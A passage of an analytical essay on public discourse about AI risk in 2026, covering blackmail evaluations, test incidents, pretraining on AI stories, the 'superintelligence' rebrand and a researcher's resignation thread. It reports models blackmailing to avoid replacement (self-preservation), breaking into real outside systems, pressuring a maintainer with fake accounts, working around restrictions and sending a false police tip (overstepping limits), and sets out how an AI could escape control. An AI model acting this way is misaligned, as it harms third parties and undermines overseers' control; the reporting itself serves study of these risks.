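The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, which is the detail most easily lost. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic wrote that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when these were available. No model misbehaved when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, and Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in real use. The Decoder reported that Claude had acted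 "on its own, without being prompted to act maliciously". This is accurate but easy to misunderstand without knowing how few choices the model had.

The 96 percent is therefore the rate of blackmail in a situation where almost nothing else would work. The tests did not measure how often such a situation arises. If one email agent in a million ever faced one and behaved as Claude Opus 4 did, there would be about one blackmail attempt per million agents.

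Critics say such tests mislead the public. They argue that a model told about a secret affair, given a deadline and left only one way out is finishing a story the researchers began, and that newspapers then report the ending as a discovery about AI. Anthropic conceded that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, but said it wanted to find failures before they happened in real use. It added that offering only one harmful way out made misbehaviour easier to count and compare between models. Carmakers run crash tests for similar reasons, and people do not generally read the results as forecasts of how often drivers will crash.

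The tests are good evidence for Anthropic's main conclusion that safety training did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour, because a few clear failures are enough to establish that. The scenario also did not determine the outcome, since rates of harmful behaviour ranged from 0 to 96 percent across models given the same prompt. But the objection does apply to anyone who treated the percentages as a measure of how Claude normally behaves.

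Reports of such tests also use the kind of humanlike words that LaCroix and colleagues criticise. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects people's views of AI in an experiment with 815 people in the United States. Most participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plainer wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the plainer version referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to participants' views on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of severe dangers, and their views changed substantially.

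This suggests that the events in a story affect readers more than its humanlike verbs do, so replacing "blackmailed" with a more technical phrase might not help much. But participants read for only one session, and Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of reading such language have a gradual effect.

### When the outside systems were real

Sceptics could fairly respond to the blackmail stories by saying that the blackmail had happened only in a simulation. In 2026 that reply stopped applying to every test, because models entered real outside systems during some of them. In July, OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

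In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's headline in August was *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Here "during testing" described only the circumstances of a real intrusion, whereas "simulated test" in 2023 had meant that nothing real had happened.

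In a July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. The result is evidence against relying on some people's hope that models misbehave in tests only because they recognise them as tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often, though their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested.

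Anthropic reported further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, which *Fortune* covered that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

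The details of a test still matter. The AI Security Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so its result does not show how often the public version would attack anyone. The incidents also do not confirm the blackmail scenario, because the models in Anthropic's four cases were recklessly pursuing assigned tasks, not trying to avoid replacement. But leaving out the word "test" now distorts a story less than it did in 2025, because the incidents affected systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in one. When a resignation thread spread widely that September, many readers had already heard of AI systems acting outside their tests.

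### Stories about dangerous AI as training data

Developers train language models on internet text that includes news stories, film plots and research papers about dangerous AI. If a model learns from that text how an AI typically behaves, stories about misbehaving AI could make later models misbehave more, which would lead to more stories.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this loop by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text, but the text differed in how it presented AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly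 for one model and well for the other. These included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios and asked them to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as one that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and the added documents described AI systems in similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so these scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

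| Training text | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories about badly behaved AI do harm is weaker than the evidence that stories about well-behaved AI help. Adding stories about badly behaved AI raised harmful choices by only 6 points on the article scenarios, to about the rate expected from random choice, and had no effect on the textbook scenarios. Removing discussion of AI lowered harmful choices in both sets. But the filter removed neutral discussion as well as frightening stories, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the frightening ones.

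Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34 percent of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model with added good examples. The model with added bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. However, the harmful behaviour persisted in some versions where they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

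These models were far less capable than the leading ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting as an agent with access to email. The added documents were far more concentrated than press coverage, averaging nearly 2,800 per article scenario. Nobody has shown that reports of the blackmail tests made any later model more likely to blackmail.

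If the loop exists, these results suggest that developers could weaken it without anyone suppressing frightening stories. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it.

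## Superintelligence: a technical term adopted by companies and by a US executive order

In its technical sense, "superintelligence" means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Since 2024, several companies have used the word for products they hope to sell. Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including spam filters. People who want to prohibit superintelligence still use the word in roughly its technical sense.

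### Good's argument and Bostrom's definition

In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

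Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

Bostrom defined superintelligence in a 1998 paper as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field. He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would run on. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they perform worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

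In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the word to technology executives, Bostrom also expressed Good's intelligence explosion as a formula. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If the system does the work itself and the difficulty stays the same, the skill applied grows with its ability, and its ability doubles at regular intervals. But if improvement gets harder in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel out and the system gains the same amount each year. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so an explosion is far from certain.

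The fear of losing control depends on a system exceeding human ability, but not on an intelligence explosion. A chess program can beat every human player but can't stop its owner from shutting it down. A system slightly worse than people at planning might try to avoid shutdown, but its operators would have a good chance of noticing and stopping it. To escape control permanently, a system would have to outdo people at whatever they might use against it, such as computer security, strategy and persuasion. The argument therefore depends on "nearly every field" as much as on "far exceeds".

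However, someone who hears the definition without this argument could easily take it as a promise.

### What companies kept of the definition

OpenAI at first used the word "superintelligence" while warning of its dangers. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and wrote that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction. It dissolved the team in May 2024. A year later Altman wrote that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

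Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the team, left OpenAI that May and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June. The founders promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and said they would not be distracted by selling anything else first. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not "trust and safety" (content moderation). He kept almost all of the technical meaning of "superintelligence", including the danger, but treated the danger as a reason for a careful company to build it. Investors valued the company, which had no product, at about $32 billion in April 2025.

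Meta changed the meaning more. In June 2025 it gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, and in July Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that would help them pursue their goals, make things and be better friends, and he thought it would probably reach them through glasses that see what the wearer sees. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" but did not define superintelligence.

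Zuckerberg kept the claim of extraordinary ability but left out the question Good and Bostrom had asked, which was whether humanity could control even one such system. In his letter, each customer directs their own system as they would a phone. If these systems were far more capable than the best human minds, the control problem would arise with every customer's system.

Meta uses "superintelligence" for a consumer product, but Wang, its chief AI officer, has since used the word in its older sense. Giella (2026), in the Newsweek report *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his warning that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang also urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

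In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted specialised AI kept within limits, not an unbounded system with a great deal of autonomy. One of his examples was "medical superintelligence". Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a group of doctors solved about 20 percent. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap was larger than it would be in a hospital.

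Suleyman's limits are a sensible response to the old warning, because a system limited to medicine has fewer ways to resist its operators. But such a system lacks the breadth that defines a superintelligence. If being better than people in one field were enough, the chess programs of the 1990s would also count as superintelligences.

### Campaigns to prohibit it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably. In the introduction, the organisers described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

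Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. More than 100,000 other people signed later. The 2023 pause letter had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, a limit that a developer could hope to check. The new demand affected no existing product, so someone who liked chatbots could support it. But nobody can measure in advance whether a planned system will outperform people at essentially everything. The signatories also did not specify how much scientific agreement would be enough, or who would judge it.

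Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faced the problem of measurement when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill's supporters believe that nobody could enforce a law against a superintelligent machine, so a ban that covered only finished superintelligence would take effect too late. The bill would therefore outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

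Including precursors makes a ban easier to enforce but extends it to systems that nobody would call superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected to this in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). This is a fair objection to any list of early signs, because a trait that appears on the way to superintelligence may already be present in a useful product. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, the process Good described in 1965. Congress has not passed either ban.

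### The order of 29 September 2026

President Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September. That day, Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported for Axios that official documents would adopt the term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, recounts that Trump then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

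A week after the speech, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Hours later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The order requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". This applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that are not statutes. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law" and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump gave his science adviser,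 Michael Kratsios, 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the legal definition of AI.

Until Congress acts, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. That includes very simple systems, because a 2020 statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of human-defined objectives.

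| System | Superintelligence by Bostrom's definition? | Super Intelligence under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that predicts which emails are spam | No | Yes |
| A chess program that no human can beat | No, because it is good at only one thing | Yes |
| A diagnostic system that outperforms doctors | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| An AI far better than the best people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes |

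The statute's phrase "human-defined objectives" also makes the original worry awkward to discuss, because people who fear losing control of AI think a system may come to pursue objectives that nobody defined.

The order looks like a case of repurposing. Trump's change was clearly deliberate, and he has been open about wanting a more flattering name. There is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that the order's drafters knew the older sense. The companies whose leaders visited the White House that day had published essays about superintelligence, and the president's science adviser had very likely come across the word. On 4 December, Trump said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful, although he was probably joking about the name.

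### The administration's reasons and its critics

Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, reports that Trump objected mainly to the word "artificial", which to him suggested something fake, whereas he found the technology "actually amazing". In the order, he argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the old term came into use, and that they amplify human ingenuity rather than merely imitating it. Stanciuc traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy's choice, too, was partly promotional, since he wanted to set his subject apart from Wiener's cybernetics.

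The new name accompanied a policy that favoured working with AI companies over regulating them, an approach Vice-President Vance praised, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On the day of the order, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their most advanced models, independent assessments of those controls, and board oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days before the order, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation.

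Critics saw the order as an attempt to improve AI's image when many people wanted to restrain the technology. Politico described it as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Axios wrote of an effort by Trump and chief executives to "shed AI's toxic branding", a phrase that appears in Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). The Novaknown article also reports that Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares on 21 August. The purchase gives him a financial interest in Meta's success, but it is weak evidence about why he chose the name, because every other AI company can use it too.

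Mills quotes a business owner, Liam Lafferty, who fears that a branding exercise will distract from accountability, privacy and security. Mills also objects that the order confuses present products with a theoretical machine, and writes that no current system approaches superintelligence. That last claim is too strong, because AI systems now outdo the best specialists at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, though they are still far from doing so in nearly every field. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the new name, which also applies at the Pentagon, more aspirational than accurate.

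The administration has a reasonable case against the word "artificial", which suggests imitation. It has hardly any case for "super", because the order also covers spam filters, and remarkable progress at the leading laboratories does not make that word fit them. The critics are right that the change reduces clarity, but their claim that Trump wanted to weaken the campaign for a ban is an inference from timing. He and his officials have given other reasons, and the accord at least shows that they were willing to discuss risk on the same day.

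### How agencies have used the term since

On 8 October Trump posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!" Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, notes that the White House was still using the term. The menu on the order's web page lists "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's priorities.

Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December but that several departments mixed "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial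 Separations (AXIS).

Other agencies have changed their pages or promised to. NASA's explainer on AI, which Friesen (2024) wrote more than two years before the order, is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has announced that it is updating its communications. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

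Officials outside the federal executive have mostly kept the term "artificial intelligence". On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using it, whatever term the federal government used. In early December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for leading language models that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or were close to it. Lieu was defending something like the technical sense, although he wrote the term as two words, as Trump does.

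Spelling doesn't reliably show which sense someone intends, and the two spellings sound the same in speech. Technology companies usually write the term as one word and the order uses two capitalized words, but the headline of Giella's own article uses the one-word form in "superintelligence rebrand".

### One sentence under both meanings

In September 2026 the United States announced talks with China about AI, which Axios reported under the headline *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

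In the technical sense, the talks would be about machines more capable than people, which nobody has built yet. Officials might discuss how to detect an attempt to build one, whether to limit it and what to do if one escaped control. Under the order's definition, they could spend the whole meeting on chip exports, facial recognition or chatbots for children. A voter who signed the 2025 statement might read the sentence and believe the two governments had taken up their cause, while one who knows about the order might assume it meant ordinary trade talks and miss a real negotiation about losing control of such machines.

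The negotiators would face this problem in translation, because Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*) and superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*), and a translator has to decide which the Americans mean. If the translator chooses the second, the Chinese government may send specialists in the control of future systems to meet Americans who have come to talk about drones. The ambiguity would be riskier in a promise than in a dialogue. If both governments pledged never to let super intelligence control nuclear weapons, the pledge would forbid nothing that exists today if the term were read in its technical sense, but it could cover simple decision software that a country already uses if the term were read in the order's sense, and each government could accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other did not think it had made.

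An announcement of talks creates few duties that a court could enforce, but the same words could appear in a grant. If an agency forbade a university to spend its grant on "developing super intelligence", and the university trained a small program to predict crop yields, the agency could cite the order and claim a breach. The university could answer that the phrase has had a narrower meaning for decades and that a ban on all AI would make no sense in a grant for agricultural computing. A judge would look first for a definition in the grant, then at the grant's purpose. The order would be evidence of what the agency meant, but not conclusive evidence, because Trump defined the term only for that order.

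A criminal ban would raise the same question with more at stake. If Congress outlawed superintelligence without defining it, American judges would tend to resolve serious doubt about its meaning in the defendant's favour, probably by adopting the narrower sense. Wiley Rein warns that federal terminology may also diverge from international standards and state laws. If Congress adopted a definition from Kratsios that only replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the current statute, legislators who wanted to ban the machine Good described would need another term for it.

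## The September 2026 resignation thread

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post reached a very large audience and used "superintelligence" in its older and more threatening sense, three weeks before Trump signed his order on "Super Intelligence".

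Coxon made his case in seven short posts. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, but that executives choose milder words for the press. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon objected to a private company taking such a gamble. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

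*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with two earlier resignations over safety. The latest figure below comes from paddo's personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

| Resignation | Warning | Views |
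|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September |

X can count several views from the same person, so fewer than 100 million people saw the posts that night. Sharma's post had about five reposts for every thousand views, and Coxon's had about one. These ratios are rough because the counts come from different stages of each post's spread. But they suggest that people who saw Coxon's post were less likely to repost it, perhaps because X and the news media showed it to many people who did not follow AI.

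Others had given the same warning before, and Lichtenberg lists cases going back to Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. The most recent was an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic.

### Thresholds and private opinions

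In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two almost identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

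If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still break the window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to 1. Anyone who saw only the results would call the first crowd violent and the second peaceful. For the same reason, a 28-fold difference in the response to two resignations does not require a 28-fold difference in the messages or in how worried people were.

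The economist Timur Kuran applied thresholds to opinions, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He distinguished what people privately want from what they say they want. A person who hides an unpopular view avoids ridicule or punishment but has the discomfort of pretending. As more people voice the view, the likely punishment shrinks, and each person speaks out once the discomfort outweighs it. Kuran used this to explain why hardly anybody foresaw the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, although a great many citizens turned out to dislike them.

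If a preference cascade of this kind occurs, public statements should change fast while private opinions stay much the same, whereas ordinary persuasion would change private opinions too. The people with the least to lose should speak first, and the speed should surprise even those who take part. The best test is to question the same people anonymously before and after. Asking them later what they used to think works badly, because people tend to exaggerate how long they have held a view that has become safe to express.

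The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, as paddo reports, and the order in which people spoke partly fits that description. Coxon had already given up his job. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post, according to the time codes in X's post numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, supported Coxon's account within about six hours. Dario Amodei, who was the most accountable as chief executive, waited until 13 September, when he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

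But these people had hidden much less than Kuran's citizens did. Amodei had given his own p(doom) in 2023 and signed that year's extinction statement, and the July letter was public. Insiders had mostly avoided blunt language, and above all had avoided admitting plainly that they had no plan. So if there was a cascade at Anthropic, it was probably people who already agreed becoming more candid. This is only a plausible reading, because nobody seems to have questioned laboratory staff anonymously before and after the thread. Politicians are a different case. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the thread, and he may simply have changed his mind.

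### Why this thread and not the earlier ones

paddo attributes the thread's reach to the colleagues' replies, arguing that one person's resignation is only a claim but becomes a disclosure when the company's head of alignment endorses it and adds a number. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also thought that Hubinger's quick reply made the matter seem more urgent. paddo exaggerates in saying that earlier resignations were met with silence, because Altman replied to Leike in 2024 that he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Still, Altman gave no probability and did not admit that a plan was missing. Hourly view counts would show whether the thread spread faster after Hubinger's reply, but the published totals cannot.

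Others point to events over the summer. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that people had been warning about AI risk for years but that the public became more receptive in 2026. He cited the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face in July and OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August found that the situation was much worse than the first announcements implied. The newsletter Obsolete took a similar view to Lambert's, that this run of news had made the public more receptive to Coxon.

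The comparison with Sharma supports this explanation. He left the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier, before the intrusions, and drew less than a hundredth of the views. In Rogers's terms, the danger had become more observable in between. But concern about jobs and data centres' energy use had also grown, according to Forlini, and neither has much to do with a rogue AI.

Coxon and others had also prepared for the announcement. He gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, which it published 18 minutes before his first post. Three accounts that deal with AI policy reposted him within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety campaigners in advance and asked them to spread the word. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast featured Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI,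 suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (reported in Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Émile Torres, who co-invented the acronym TESCREAL, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort" (Torres (2026), *AI Safety, Explained*).

Coxon and others clearly did some preparation, but that explains the thread's fast start better than its 169 million views. Campaigners and companies arrange exclusives all the time, and Hinton had given his story to the *New York Times* in 2023. Lambert, who thinks the media work was opportunistic, says that nobody involved knew how far the thread would go. The preparation doesn't show that Coxon was insincere either, because someone who really believes that a technology may kill everyone has every reason to call a newspaper first.

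Lambert also suggests that fear is the simplest story and one that people cannot ignore. This cannot explain the difference by itself, since "the world is in peril" is just as simple, and people in the White House press room had laughed at a blunter warning in 2023. Fear does help explain which of Coxon's sentences people quoted.

The last possible explanation is political timing, since the midterm elections were exactly eight weeks away. Lichtenberg thought the immediate response from both parties set this case apart from the earlier ones. But politicians responded too late to have caused the thread's reach on the first night. Senator Sanders, for example, posted his support about fifteen hours after Coxon's first post, and Cruz commented later still. The approaching election may well explain why they responded so quickly once the thread was famous.

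So the evidence rules out two simple explanations, that a frightening message was enough and that politicians started it. It doesn't show how much the colleagues' replies, the summer's events and the media preparation each contributed, because all three were present in the one case that succeeded. Luck may also have played a part. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. They divided many of the participants into eight separate groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but one middling song came first in one group and fortieth in another. If September 2026 were repeated eight times, Coxon's thread might similarly reach 169 million views in some runs and 5 million in others.

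### The messenger and his motives

Critics quickly noticed how little time Coxon had spent at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Others said he had been there for up to four months. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Coxon's first post mentioned "three years" at "both" companies, but did not make clear how long he had spent at Anthropic.

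The criticism matters for his claims about what Anthropic's staff privately believe, since he had not known them long. But Hubinger, who had been at Anthropic for years, confirmed the claim that a newcomer was least able to support. The criticism matters less for judging his general competence. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo.

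Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, raised a different doubt in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon held his views on AI risk before he worked at a laboratory, and was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. Goertzel also cited a report that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, effective altruism's largest donors, though he described the exact amount as online gossip. He accepted that Coxon's views seemed heartfelt.

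If Goertzel is right, the story of a sudden awakening is false, but journalists supplied most of that story. In his thread, Coxon wrote about what his colleagues believed and what the companies were doing, and he did not describe any change of heart. Someone with long-standing views may report more selectively than a neutral witness would, but people who stayed at the company said the same, which supports his account.

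Forlini's complaint was more practical. She wanted "receipts": emails, screenshots, or an occasion when executives ignored a warning sign. She also objected that Coxon proposed nothing regulators could act on, which is a little unfair, because he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. But he produced no document and described no specific act of negligence, so a reader who doubted him could check only whether other insiders agreed.

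### Is doom a sales pitch?

The thread revived the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. The timing added to this suspicion because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the warnings had returned just as the share sales approached. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) called apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

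In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this argument. He accepts that the risks can be real and argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that they are buying something extraordinary. Serazio suggests that if a technology sounds powerful enough to wipe out civilisation, it also sounds capable of handling office work such as email.

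Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but anyone would write that, so his conduct is better evidence. By most accounts he left before his first shares in Anthropic vested, he called both companies irresponsible, and he suggested banning their main activity for a time. The marketing objection fits chief executives better, but even for them the evidence is mixed. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out selling OpenAI's shares in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He may have had other reasons too, but a company that used fear to sell its shares would be unlikely to put off the sale.

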